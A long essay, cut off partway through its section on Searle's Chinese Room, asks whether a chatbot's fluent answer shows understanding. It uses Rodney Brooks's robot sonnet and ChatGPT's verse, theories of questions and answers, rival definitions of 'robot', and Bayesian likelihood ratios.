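# Does a chatbot's fluent answer show that it understood the question? The case of "What is a robot?"

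## Two sonnets about robots

A chatbot is a computer program that people converse with in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, runs on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions. Chatbots write grammatical, well-organised prose and verse on almost any subject. When a person answers a question this way, listeners normally conclude that the person understood it. People disagree about whether the same conclusion is justified for a chatbot.

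In 2020 the editors of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks what a robot is, and he replied with a sonnet. In 2023 he showed an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that poem next to a robot sonnet that ChatGPT had written at his request. The two poems make the dispute easier to examine, partly because the original question is plain. The form also helps, because a sonnet is strict enough to look difficult and common enough that a writer can write one without having much to say.

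### The sonnet Brooks wrote

Brooks co-founded the robot maker iRobot, once directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, and in 2019 helped to found Robust.AI, which at the time wrote software for other companies' mobile robots. According to the blog Boing Boing, which reprinted the first eight lines of the poem, the magazine asked him "What is a robot?" and he got the idea of answering in verse from Warren McCulloch, a neuroscientist who enjoyed writing sonnets. In *AMRs Way Back in 2020*, an article from about 2025, Brooks recalls that he was asked for a definition and, miserable in the first weeks of the pandemic, decided to have some fun with it. He dated the poem 17 March 2020 and modelled it on Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", with the robot in place of the beloved. In *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*, he calls it his favourite of everything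 he has written for the magazine.

The 2025 article goes through the poem two lines at a time and explains what he meant. He had in mind autonomous mobile robots, or AMRs, the wheeled machines that find their own way around warehouses, hospitals and factories. In the fourth line he tells the robot, "You sense and act but don't see or emote." The contrast between sensing and seeing is a technical one, though the line sounds like a poet's complaint about cold machines. He used "sense" to mean detecting that something is in the way and "see" to mean recognising what it is. Neural networks that could label objects in images had been around for eight years, but commercial mobile robots carried too little computing power to run them. They relied on lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest surface by bouncing a laser beam off it. An AMR's lidar scans a single horizontal plane, 20 to 30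 centimetres above the floor, to save money, so the robot can stop short of a table leg without recognising that there is a table.

The line about making "fast maps with laser light" refers to simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). A robot in an unfamiliar building measures distances as it moves and builds a floor plan while working out its own position in the unfinished plan. Each task depends on the other, and errors accumulate because position estimates based on the turning of the robot's wheels soon drift. Brooks worked on this problem in the 1980s. He proposed storing each observation with its uncertainty and letting the uncertainty grow from one observation to the next. When the robot confidently recognised a place it had already visited, it could reduce its current uncertainty and apply a smaller correction to the earlier observations. Raja Chatila and Jean-Paul Laumond, working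 in Toulouse, presented the same idea at the same conference in 1985. The technique took decades of further research to become practical.

In the next line the robot compares shapes to "object libraries", by which Brooks means stored fragments of outline. The robot keeps its map as a collection of straight lines, and it finds its position and heading by matching groups of those lines for size, placement and angle. Without the commentary, a reader could easily think that the robot recognises objects after all, two lines after Brooks has denied that it sees.

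The path planning in the poem is equally specific. An AMR of 2020 could plan a route across thousands of square metres at a reasonable speed, whereas the planners Brooks had worked on in the early 1980s needed minutes on a $100,000 computer. The robot moved clumsily when the building had changed since it made its map, for instance when somebody had left an object in an aisle. The learning that he puts at "the tiniest little bit" was only the learning of the map. Brooks admits that writing that these robots "touch and grasp" was generous, since the most they could do was push or pull a bin of one particular shape at a docking station.

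Brooks explained his poem five years after writing it, so he may have found more in it than he put there. His company also now sells a camera-based alternative to the machines he describes, which could bias his account. But his technical claims fit the poem's wording closely, and other engineers could check them against real equipment. A more serious problem is that he described only one class of machine at one date, which leaves out the welding arm in a car factory, and "robot" has several rival definitions. The poem is therefore a knowledgeable but incomplete answer, and Brooks himself considers at least one of its phrases too kind.

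### The sonnet he asked ChatGPT for

On 28 November 2023 Brooks gave the morning keynote at an MIT symposium on generative AI, the family of systems that produce new text and images. His theme was that people overestimate these systems. MIT News' *What does the future hold for generative AI?* reports that he explained how ChatGPT works and showed the two sonnets side by side. The reporter describes ChatGPT's poem as a sonnet about robots in the style of Sonnet 18 and an example of what the reporter calls the model's "incredible capabilities". The article doesn't include the poem, the wording of Brooks's request or any opinion of his about the result. No recording, transcript or slides have turned up, although MIT put many of the week's events on YouTube and the keynote may be among them.

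The prompt and the poem are both missing, and the prompt matters more because it would show what ChatGPT was asked. If Brooks asked for a sonnet about robots, as the article suggests, ChatGPT never received the question that the magazine's editors had put to Brooks.

Brooks discussed ChatGPT's understanding and its verse in two other pieces, but did not judge the robot sonnet of 2023 in either. In *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, published at about the time of the keynote, he denied that ChatGPT understands as people do, since it has no grounding in physical reality, and conceded that this conflicted with an argument he had made in 2002. For *A Prophetic Poem about Artificial Intelligence Written in 1961*, published in November 2025, he told ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to imagine that it was 1961 and write a poem about artificial intelligence, then compared the results with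 one that the American poet Adrienne Rich had written that year. He found hers more emotional and more genuine, and suspected that the programs had read too much bad human verse. He also faulted both machine poems for mentioning silicon, a word he doubted anybody would have applied to computers in 1961.

In April 2023 the online poetry magazine *Snakeskin* published another ChatGPT sonnet about a robot. Its editor, George Simmers, had obtained the poem in under a minute by giving ChatGPT a title and asking for a sonnet to go with it. It uses Shakespeare's rhyme scheme, and its thought turns at the ninth line, as a sonnet's should. The robot is the speaker, and it spends eight lines on its data, its programming and the feelings it lacks. Then a question arises in the night, and in the final couplet the robot becomes "more than steel" for a moment.

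Simmers called it a proper sonnet and thought it "just about" qualified as a real poem, but he had doubts about the content. He argued that the robot that would like to have feelings is a stock figure invented by people, which the program had picked up from them and repeated uncritically. The figure also flatters human readers, since it implies that machines may be cleverer than people but have no souls.

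A comparison with Brooks's poem supports him. Both poems describe a robot largely by negation. Brooks writes that his robot does not see, which corrects something a reader might well have believed about a robot in 2020 and has a technical reason behind it. ChatGPT writes that its robot does not dream, which is equally true of any household appliance. Apart from the steel and a vague duty to explore, hardly anything in the *Snakeskin* sonnet would distinguish a robot from an office computer. The poems that Brooks collected in 2025 also use negation. Gemini's thinking machine has no flesh, and ChatGPT's needs no sleep, food or breath. Still, Simmers had given ChatGPT a title and not a question, so it would be unfair to fault its sonnet for not telling us what a robot is.

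### How a chatbot produces text

Brooks, in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, described the basic procedure in March 2023, and he described it again at MIT. The language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, which may be only part of a word). The program picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The probability of a whole poem is therefore a product, in which each word has a probability given all the words before it:

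P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

If a request mentioned Sonnet 18, "Shall" would be a probable first word, and "thee" would be almost certain after "Shall I compare". These probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each step, slightly adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word more probable. ChatGPT 3.5 has 175 billion parameters, according to MIT News.

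ChatGPT picks words with some randomness, as Brooks notes, so the same request brings different answers at different times. In the MIT comparison, the audience saw one of the many sonnets that ChatGPT might have produced that day, and the article does not mention whether Brooks took the first or chose among several. A single poem is a performance, and he had warned that spring against mistaking performance for competence.

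A model trained only to predict the next word may continue "What is a robot?" with "What is a computer?", because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore add a second stage of training. People write example replies to sample requests, and the model learns to produce similar ones. Then people, or other models, compare alternative replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. ChatGPT has had this second stage since its launch, and describing it only as next-word prediction omits a stage that matters to the question of understanding. The second stage favours replies that fit what the user wanted, which is a reason to expect more from ChatGPT than repeated web text. But it also favours replies that merely look right to whoever is comparing them.

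Current models usually reason before they answer. They first generate working text, which is sometimes long and often hidden from the user, where they can plan a poem, draft a line, count its syllables and discard it. Developers strengthen this ability by giving the model problems, scoring its attempts and making the successful approaches more likely. MIT News, reporting the keynote, contrasted a human writer who thinks in whole phrases with a program that attends only to the next word. Although the model still produces one word at a time, that description doesn't fit very well when it can discard three drafts before it replies.

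The version of ChatGPT that Brooks showed in 2023 is now outdated. The leading models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

Chatbots' verse has improved too. Simmers, in Snakeskin's *The Third Wave*, called ChatGPT's first attempts at poems "laughably poor" and printed a recent machine-written poem as evidence of progress. In a later essay, Snakeskin's *Beyond Top Down?*, he made a more careful comparison by asking two chatbots, about two years apart, for a poem about trigger warnings. ChatGPT had written clunky, greetings-card rhyming couplets. The newer system, xAI's Grok, wrote free verse that ended with the smell of rain on warm asphalt, which he thought much more sophisticated. He still had his old doubt, and wrote that Grok had selected a detail that other people respond to,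 with no experience of its own to test it against.

### Fluency, literal compliance and understanding

Simmers's two judgements, that the writing got better and that his doubt remained, are about different properties, and the rest of the discussion depends on distinguishing them. *Fluency* means being grammatical, coherent and right for the genre, whatever the text says. Small amounts of it can be very easy to produce. Snakeskin also carries Simmers's account of a program he wrote for a home computer in the 1980s, which filled sentence patterns with words drawn at random from lists. Most of its output was amusing nonsense, but one day it printed "My knife imagined a death", and he was struck by how poetic that sounded. The program had no information about knives, not even that they are sharp. Fourteen coherent lines are much harder to get than one lucky sentence, and random draws from a word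 list would not produce them.

*Literal compliance* means doing what the words of a prompt require, whether or not the result answers the asker's question. A request for a sonnet about robots requires fourteen lines about robots in the right metre and rhyme. The *Snakeskin* sonnet complies. Gemini's 1961 poem complies less well, if Brooks is right about silicon. Compliance is some evidence of comprehension, since a program that ignored the request would be unlikely to get both the form and the subject right. But a writer can comply by drawing on what everybody already associates with robots.

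*Understanding the question* means grasping what the asker wants to know and choosing the content of the answer accordingly, even when the wording or the required form changes. It comes in degrees. This definition doesn't require consciousness or a body, so it is weaker than the understanding Brooks means, which must be grounded in the physical world. But we can gather evidence about whether a chatbot meets it.

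An answer can have one of the three properties without another. Brooks concedes that his rhyme of "libraries" with "clumsily" is clumsy, so his answer lapses in fluency even though he knew very well what the editors wanted. If he had sent them a paragraph of prose after they insisted on a sonnet, he would have failed to comply but might still have understood them perfectly. The *Snakeskin* poem is fluent and compliant, but it doesn't test understanding because Simmers asked no question.

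Brooks left evidence on the hardest part of the definition, the change of form. He later restated the same content in prose, gave reasons for each line, explained what the object libraries were and withdrew the claim about grasping. The public record of ChatGPT's 2023 sonnet is a single poem, shown once on a screen, with no second answer to compare it with.

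## What counts as an answer to "What is a robot?"

We need some idea of what would answer the question before we can judge whether a poem shows a grasp of it. Philosophers and linguists have a general theory of answers that works well for questions such as who is coming to dinner. For "What is a robot?" we also need to draw on Plato, and on the engineers and lawyers who have tried to write a definition.

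### Questions and their possible answers

In 1958 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that knowing the meaning of a question is knowing what counts as an answer to it. He held that every answer is a statement, even if the speaker says only a name, and that the possible answers to a question exclude one another and together cover every possibility. In *Questions*, the logicians Groenendijk and Stokhof describe the result as a partition. A question divides all the ways the world might be into blocks that don't overlap, and a complete answer identifies the block that contains the actual world.

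Suppose the only possible dinner guests are Paul and Nina. "Who is coming to dinner?" then has four complete answers: both, only Paul, only Nina, or neither. With n possible guests there are 2ⁿ. Groenendijk and Stokhof call a reply a partial answer if it excludes at least one of the complete answers, so "Paul is coming", which excludes two of the four, qualifies. They prefer replies that exclude more complete answers. Between two replies that exclude the same ones, they prefer the one with less unrequested information.

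An answer in this sense can be false. Somebody who answers that Gerald Ford was President of the United States in 1978 is wrong, but has understood what the asker wanted to know. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, which also discusses the reply that the President in 1978 was someone over three inches tall. At least one theorist accepts this reply as a correct answer. On Groenendijk and Stokhof's account it isn't even a partial answer, because it rules out nobody who might have held the office. It is still grammatical, true and on the subject, much like the statement in the *Snakeskin* sonnet that a robot does not dream.

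Philosophers still disagree about how much of Hamblin's proposal is correct. According to *Hamblins zweites Fragen-Postulat aus inferentialistischer Sicht* (2014), it holds only in a heavily modified form, and understanding a question is a matter of degree. The point about degree seems right for "What is a robot?", since a person can know roughly what the editors of an engineering magazine are asking and still misjudge how much detail they want.

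We can apply the theory to "What is a robot?" if we pretend for now that it is only about which things are robots. Nine doubtful cases, each of which either is a robot or isn't, can be sorted in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and a definition precise enough to settle all nine picks out one. If washing machines are among the nine, the statement that they are not robots cuts the number to 256. But even a complete list of nine verdicts wouldn't help the asker decide whether a tenth machine is a robot.

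### Why examples are not enough

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates objects to a list offered as a definition. He asks what virtue is, and Meno replies that a man's virtue is to manage the city's affairs, a woman's is to manage the household, and children, old men and slaves have virtues of their own. Socrates says he was looking for one virtue and has found a swarm. He compares this to asking what a bee is and being told that bees come in many kinds, when he wanted to know what makes them all bees.

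In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks the same kind of question about piety. He puts it to Euthyphro, who considers himself an expert on the subject and is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer. Euthyphro first answers that piety is what he is doing now. Socrates wants a standard for telling whether any action is pious, and one example doesn't provide it.

Euthyphro later proposes that the pious is whatever all the gods love. This definition is general and might pick out exactly the right actions. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether the things are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro says the gods love them because they are pious. In that case the gods' love can't be what makes them pious, so he has described something that happens to pious things without explaining what piety is. "A robot is whatever people call a robot"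 has the same defect. It may sort every machine correctly, but it doesn't explain why a Roomba counts and a dishwasher doesn't.

Socrates assumes that all the things we call by one name share some feature that explains the name. Ludwig Wittgenstein denied this for the word "game", arguing that board games, card games and ball games have only overlapping resemblances. "Robot" may well be a word like this. Someone who thinks so can still respond sensibly to "What is a robot?" by rejecting the assumption that all robots share such a feature. Theorists call this a corrective answer, and most don't count it as a direct answer, but for our purposes it would be wrong to treat it as a failure to understand the question.

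### What the asker means

The sentence "What is a robot?" means the same whoever says it, but a child in a museum and a customs officer with a tariff schedule want different answers. The British philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the standard example, "Could you close the door?" The question is literally about whether the hearer is able to close the door, but the speaker means it as a request, so a hearer who only says "Yes" has misunderstood the speaker.

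Grice explained how hearers manage this with his cooperative principle. People expect each other's contributions to suit the purpose of the conversation. A contribution should be true, relevant and clear, and should give as much information as needed but no more. If a driver mentions that the car is low on petrol and the passenger mentions a station round the corner, the driver may conclude that the passenger believes the station is open, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. These demands can conflict, for instance when a speaker lacks the evidence to be as informative as the hearer would like.

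The editors who wrote to Brooks asked a roboticist when they could have used a dictionary, so they probably wanted something a dictionary wouldn't give them, perhaps an expert's opinion on what counts as a robot. Brooks could rely on that, and on their knowing who he was. A chatbot that receives only the question from a stranger has much less context, and a dictionary definition might be its most sensible reply.

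### Rival definitions

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in Prague in 1920, and derives from a Slavonic word for forced labour. In a blog post complaining that people have twice hijacked the word, Brooks points out that Čapek's robots were flesh and blood, manufactured from artificial protoplasm and easy to mistake for human beings. He originally dated the change from protoplasm to machinery to about 1940, when Isaac Asimov published his first robot story. Readers then found newspapers using "robot" for mechanical men in the late 1920s, and Brooks accepted the correction.

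Brooks objects to the use of the word "robot" for software. In 1994 website owners began to post a file called robots.txt, which tells web crawlers, the programs that index the web, which pages to leave alone. The same year, people began calling programs that converse "chatterbots". Brooks has spent his life on physical machines and wants the older sense, which he takes from an Oxford dictionary: a machine that can carry out a complex series of actions automatically, especially one that a computer can program.

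Engineers often define a robot more briefly as a machine that senses, thinks and acts, and Robotics & Automation News (2025) gives this as the basic definition. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, offered three alternatives at a roundtable published in Robohub's *Why is it so difficult to define 'robot'?* (2016). A robot might be an artificial device that senses its environment and acts purposefully on or in it, an artificial intelligence with a body, or a machine that automatically carries out useful work. These definitions cover different machines. A machine that stamps out bottle tops all day fits the third because it does useful work automatically, but it needs no intelligence and hardly any senses.

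The nearest thing to an official definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a robot is a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, manipulates objects or positions them. "Actuated" means that motors or something similar move it. Autonomy is the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", so an arm that a person steers from a distance is only a "robotic device". Frank Tobe, the publisher of a robotics news site, predicted in Robohub's *U of Washington Tech Policy Lab answers the question* (2016) that software such as Amazon's Echo would soon change the definition. But ISO's draft revision of December 2025, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the same sentence, which still requires a robot to be a mechanism.

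ISO gives no minimum for the "degree" of autonomy. In a note, it suggests judging a machine by the quality of its decisions and its independence from people, but these criteria are little help with borderline cases. The International Federation of Robotics uses ISO's definition to count industrial robots, but its figures for service robots include some manually controlled machines with little or no autonomy, such as surgical robots, in which the law may forbid autonomy.

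### The definitions on hard cases

After the roundtable, Robohub asked its readers which of nine things were robots and received 78 responses. The table compares some of the results with three of the definitions. Several of the verdicts are debatable, particularly those on the washing machine.

| Case | Senses, thinks and acts | Does useful work automatically | ISO definition | Robohub readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
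| Washing machine | Arguably, if it adjusts the cycle to the load | Yes | Probably not, as a turning drum hardly manipulates or positions anything | 79% said it is not a robot |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | Only if a move in a game is an act | Doubtful | No, it is not a mechanism | 65% said it is not |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Yes | Yes | 89% said it is |
| Industrial arm | Only if it has sensors | Yes | Yes, with an entry of its own | 92% said it is |
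| Synthetic bacteria | They sense and act, but hardly think | Doubtful | Doubtful | 66% said they are not |

The useful-work definition looks too broad, since it admits the washing machine. Requiring only that a machine sense and act doesn't exclude much more. A reader of Brooks's blog conceded that an ordinary thermostat would qualify as a robot, though a degenerate one, and Brooks worried about household gadgets with an internet connection. Requiring a machine to sense also excludes some machines that nearly everybody calls robots. The first industrial robots, which General Motors installed in 1961, repeated their movements whether or not any sheet metal was in front of them, and according to Brooks they had neither senses nor computers. Brooks's reader would have excluded such arms on principle but let them keep the name because engineers had used it for decades. Two thirds of the respondents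 rejected the bacteria, although an artificial organism is closer to the robots in Čapek's play than a Roomba is.

Other readers of Brooks's blog thought the worst misuse was calling a remotely controlled machine a robot, and Brooks admitted he had done this at iRobot with some of the company's military machines. At the roundtable, the roboticist Sabine Hauert took the opposite view, pointing out that a remotely controlled robot may still steer itself part of the time and that human input doesn't stop it from being a robot.

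The poll proves very little. The respondents were self-selected readers of a robotics website who had presumably just read an article explaining that most technologists don't regard software bots as robots. Even if the 78 had been a random sample, the margin of error on the AlphaGo figure would be about 11 percentage points either way. Each respondent accounts for 1.3 points, so the Roomba's lead over the humanoid robot, 89% to 88%, was probably one person. And even a large majority shows only how people apply the word, not what about the machine makes them apply it. The results are still useful for choosing test cases, since respondents nearly all agreed about alarm clocks and mobile phones but were divided on AlphaGo and the bacteria.

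Lawmakers have a more practical reason to care, and they have reached different results. In July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security, and defined them as mobile robots. Tom's Hardware reports that the definition covers robot vacuum cleaners but not fixed industrial arms. This doesn't contradict the 92% in the poll, because the FCC was not trying to define robots in general. Its exemption, as the law firm Pillsbury summarises it, still refers to the fixed arms as robots.

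Defining machines by their shape has worked badly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) discusses a Senate bill against certain foreign humanoids that covers anything resembling a human silhouette, so courts would have to decide whether that includes a robot with two arms and wheels. Another bill covers machines that walk on two or four limbs, which leaves out a machine with six legs. In both cases, the security risk that worried the senators doesn't depend on whether a machine has legs or how many it has.

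Andra Keay concluded at the Robohub roundtable that any general definition depends on the field and the stage of technology. She also joked that "a robot is anything that doesn't work well, yet", because once a machine does its job, people start calling it a vacuum cleaner or a car. The evidence supports her conclusion. ISO's definition is the most careful, but it was written for standards committees, and a senator or a poet could reasonably want another. There is no single correct answer to check a chatbot's response against, so any test has to look at what kind of response it is.

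### Three marks of an answer

A response that answers "What is a robot?" should have three properties, which we can call exclusion, reason and substitution.

*Exclusion* means that the answer rules some things out. This is Groenendijk and Stokhof's condition for a partial answer, and it is easy to meet. "A robot is a machine" meets it by ruling out cats, but "Robots are all around us" does not meet it.

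*Reason* means that the answer gives a basis for the exclusion that a person could apply to a new case. Socrates demanded this of Euthyphro. ISO's requirement of autonomy excludes the remotely operated arm, and it would also exclude a remotely operated submarine. Simply stating that washing machines are not robots gives no basis for judging other cases.

*Substitution* means that the response would become wrong if we replaced "robot" with another noun. Grice's demand for relevance suggests this criterion, since a reply that would suit a similar question equally well makes little use of the question asked. The replacement should be something close to a robot, such as a computer, a car or a dishwasher, because almost any sentence about robots is false of bananas. For example, "A tireless servant made of steel and wire" fails this test because it also describes a dishwasher quite well.

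None of the three marks requires the response to be true. A person who defines a robot as a machine with legs, because a machine must walk to do human work, has still answered the question, though wrongly. Keay's refusal to give a general definition also counts as an answer. She rules out every definition meant to hold for all fields and periods, she does so because usage shifts as the technology matures, and her claim would be false of triangles. Somebody could also memorize ISO's definition and recite it without understanding it. The response would have all three marks, so a good answer is only initial evidence about whoever produced it.

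### Brooks's sonnet as an answer

Brooks's poem meets these standards better than one might expect of a poem. He describes the robot as simpler than living creatures and says that it doesn't see or have emotions, which excludes animals, people and any machine that recognises objects. In lines four to eight, which put "sense, think, act" into verse, the robot senses, makes a map, matches shapes, plans a path, then rolls and grasps. A reader could use that list to exclude a washing machine, which has no path to plan. But Brooks gives the technical reason why the robot doesn't see only in his later commentary.

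If we substitute another machine for the robot, some of the poem's lines still fit and others don't. The lines about laser maps and rolling would be absurd in a poem about an office computer. They would fit a driverless car quite well, but the later lines about touching and grasping would not. The last four lines, in which the makers pledge to pursue sentience and give their creation life, would suit almost any artificial intelligence project, including a chatbot.

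The poem fails as a general definition, and Brooks doesn't claim otherwise. It omits fixed arms, and a mobile robot with cameras good enough to recognise a table would violate its fourth line. Brooks values the poem as a dated record of what he said a robot was, and he now uses it to measure how far his company's machines have advanced. Socrates would have objected that it accurately describes only one kind of robot, as if he had asked what a bee is and been told about one species. But the editors asked in 2020, and Keay thinks something close to a dated definition is the only kind available.

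### The objection from the two prompts

Even if ChatGPT's robot sonnet of 2023 were found, it would be unfair to judge it against Brooks's answer by the same marks, because the two were asked for different things. The magazine asked Brooks for a definition, whereas ChatGPT, according to the one published report, was asked for a sonnet about robots in the style of Sonnet 18. Groenendijk and Stokhof distinguish a question, which calls for a change in what the asker knows, from a request such as "Please, open the door for me", which calls for a change in the world. Asking for a poem is a request in this sense, since it calls for a poem to be written.

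The choice of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 as the model strengthens the objection. Shakespeare praises the beloved as lovelier than a summer's day and tells them they will live for ever in the verse, but he gives so little information about them that scholars have had to look elsewhere for clues to who they were. The poem would fail the substitution test for nearly anyone. A chatbot that praised the robot in the same vague and glowing terms would have followed Shakespeare more closely than Brooks did, and would have given its user what the request literally asked for.

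ChatGPT may not have known that a roboticist was asking, so even a perceptive writer in its position might not have guessed that he wanted substance. Brooks already had his own answer, so his request was at most what philosophers call an exam question, where the asker wants a display of ability and not information. Writing a skillful sonnet was a reasonable way to display ability. So the objection succeeds. If the report describes the prompt correctly, the 2023 poem, however empty, can't show that ChatGPT misunderstood what a robot is or what the magazine wanted to know.

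The objection applies only to that occasion, because anyone can now ask a chatbot the editors' question. A suitable prompt would be: "The editors of an engineering magazine want a definition for their readers. Answer their question, 'What is a robot?', in the form of a sonnet. If the verse and the definition conflict, put the definition first." This prompt identifies who is asking and what they need, and it leaves out Shakespeare, whose example invites the chatbot to praise robots. The last sentence also removes the excuse that the chatbot knew what to say but gave it up for the sake of the rhyme.

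It is better not to tell the chatbot that the poem must make clear why a washing machine is not a robot, so that the evaluator can see whether it distinguishes robots from other machines without being told to. Adding that requirement would leave no doubt about what the asker wants, but the chatbot could then give an exclusion and a reason just by following the prompt. A poem that only praises robots would be a good response to "Write a sonnet about robots", but the editors couldn't print it as a definition.

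## When fluent language is evidence of understanding

Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot the magazine editors' question and gets back fourteen polished lines. Probability theory offers a way to calculate how much more confident the evaluator should be, before checking the content, that the chatbot understood the question. The result depends heavily on who or what wrote the answer.

### The likelihood ratio

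Let U be the hypothesis that the writer understood the question, and F the observation that the answer is fluent. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is:

P(U | F) / P(not U | F) = [P(U) / P(not U)] × [P(F | U) / P(F | not U)]

The left side is the odds that the writer understood, after the evaluator sees a fluent answer. The first bracket on the right is the odds before the evaluator sees it. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a fluent answer if the writer understood, divided by its probability if the writer didn't. If the ratio is 1, even an answer that sounds very good doesn't change the odds.

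Suppose, for illustration, that a student who understands an exam question writes a fluent answer with probability 0.8, since some students know the material but write badly. A student who doesn't understand it writes one with probability 0.05. A fluent answer is then 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 times as likely from a student who understands. If an examiner started with even odds that the student understood, a fluent answer raises them to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

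Suppose a chatbot has a 0.99 probability of answering fluently when it understands the question and 0.95 when it doesn't. The ratio is 1.04, so a fluent answer raises a 50% chance that it understood to only 51%. The chatbot's fluency is weaker evidence than the student's because the chatbot writes fluently more reliably. Developers train chatbots to produce well-formed text on any subject, whether or not they have grasped what a particular person is asking. Tangermann, in *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize*, similarly quotes Brooks as saying that language models are good at "saying what an answer should sound like".

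A garbled answer from the same chatbot would be more informative. Its probability is 0.01 if the chatbot understood and 0.05 if it didn't, a ratio of 0.2, so it lowers the probability of understanding from 50% to 17%. A fluent answer raises that probability by only one percentage point. But with these figures, only three answers in a hundred would be garbled. A garbled answer can also have causes other than misunderstanding. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues point out in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that a model can fail a test because of the format of the prompt or a limit on its output, much as a child can fail one because the wording confused her. If such accidents are equally likely whether or not the chatbot understood, they bring the ratio closer to 1.

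Collecting more fluent answers doesn't help much. If the answers were independent, the evaluator would need about 67 from the chatbot to match the evidence from one of the student's. They aren't independent, because the training that made the first answer fluent will make the next one fluent too.

A ratio near 1 is almost no evidence for or against understanding. Somebody with good reasons to be 90% confident that the chatbot understands should still be about 90% confident after reading the sonnet, and a sceptic at 10% should stay at about 10%.

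Chatbots have also made students' writing weaker evidence of understanding. In Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, an academic describes giving ChatGPT a sentence about the organisational theorist Karl Weick, the source, and a quotation from memory with the wrong year and page. ChatGPT produced a competent paragraph on Weick, which the blogger would once have taken as a sign that a student had read him. It then wrote a story about a project manager called Sarah to illustrate Weick's ideas, and a methods statement in which an ethnographer recalls observing Sarah, who doesn't exist.

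In the example, suppose half of the students who don't understand the question hand in a chatbot's text. The probability of a fluent answer without understanding then rises from 0.05 to 0.5, and the ratio falls from 16 to 1.6. The blogger now wants to look only at writing students produce offline, which would restore the original ratio of 16.

| Observation (illustrative figures) | Probability if the writer understood | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
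|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent answer, student in an exam hall | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% |
| Fluent answer, student who may have used a chatbot | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Fluent answer, chatbot | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 51% |
| Garbled answer, chatbot | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 17% |

### Brooks on performance and competence

Brooks has argued for more than ten years that people misjudge machines by applying a rule they learned by judging other people. *Performance* is what a system did on one occasion, and *competence* is the range of things it can reliably do. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) gives the example of chess programs. They play better than any human, but they can't say why a move is good, except that it leaves the opponent with worse options, and they can teach the game only by playing it.

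Brooks gave his best-known example in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). If a person tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume the person also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, and whether a three-month-old can play. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer any questions. Brooks thinks people who hear about the caption credit the program with everything a human captioner would know.

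His argument requires the rule to be reliable for people. He supports this with everyday cases, such as asking a stranger for directions and then, because she answered sensibly, asking her how to pay on the bus. In a 2023 interview, partly reprinted in Eponymous Pickle's *Rodney Brooks Talks about AI* (2023), he added that evolution ought to have made us good at such judgements. Neither is an experiment, but the likelihood ratio gives a reason to believe him. Hardly anybody learns to recognise a game of Frisbee without also learning that people can't eat a Frisbee, so a person without that knowledge would be very unlikely to give the correct caption. A program that has only learned to match labels to pixels would be likely to give the correct caption even without that knowledge.

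The claim that machines are narrow has held up less well. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* describes a similar test in which a user points a phone camera at an apple and asks the chatbot what it is, what an apple is, and which desserts one can make with apples. The chatbot answers all three capably. Current chatbots can also answer the Frisbee questions. When Brooks applied his argument to GPT-3 and GPT-4 in March 2023, he cited errors such as ChatGPT's suggestion that a smaller car might help if a table didn't fit inside. He also wrote that these models cannot reason, but their successors' proofs of open mathematical problems have made that position untenable.

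Still, the abilities that go together in a person don't always go together in a chatbot. Nonzero, although arguing for machine understanding, mentions a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't say who her son was when a user gave it her name. According to van Duijn and colleagues, models have correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then misapplied it in ways that no person who could give the definition would. So Brooks is right that we can't apply the human rule to chatbots without checking it, but he goes too far when he writes that human-style generalisations do not apply to them, since some clearly do. An evaluator needs a rule learned from observing which chatbot performances predict which others.

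The argument also shows, at most, that people have a poor reason for crediting a chatbot with some competence. The chatbot may have that competence anyway. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the opposite mistake, dismissing an animal's ability because it doesn't look human, "anthropodenial", and van Duijn and colleagues warn against making it with language models.

### Searle's Chinese Room

Several philosophers have tried to imagine perfect conversation without any understanding. A single possible case would show that conversation doesn't guarantee understanding, but conversation could still be evidence of it. The case would show only that the probability of fluent conversation without understanding, P(F | not U), is greater than zero. That probability could be 0.95 or one in a billion. Examiners sensibly go on setting exams even though a candidate could in principle memorise a perfect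 answer in a language she can't read.

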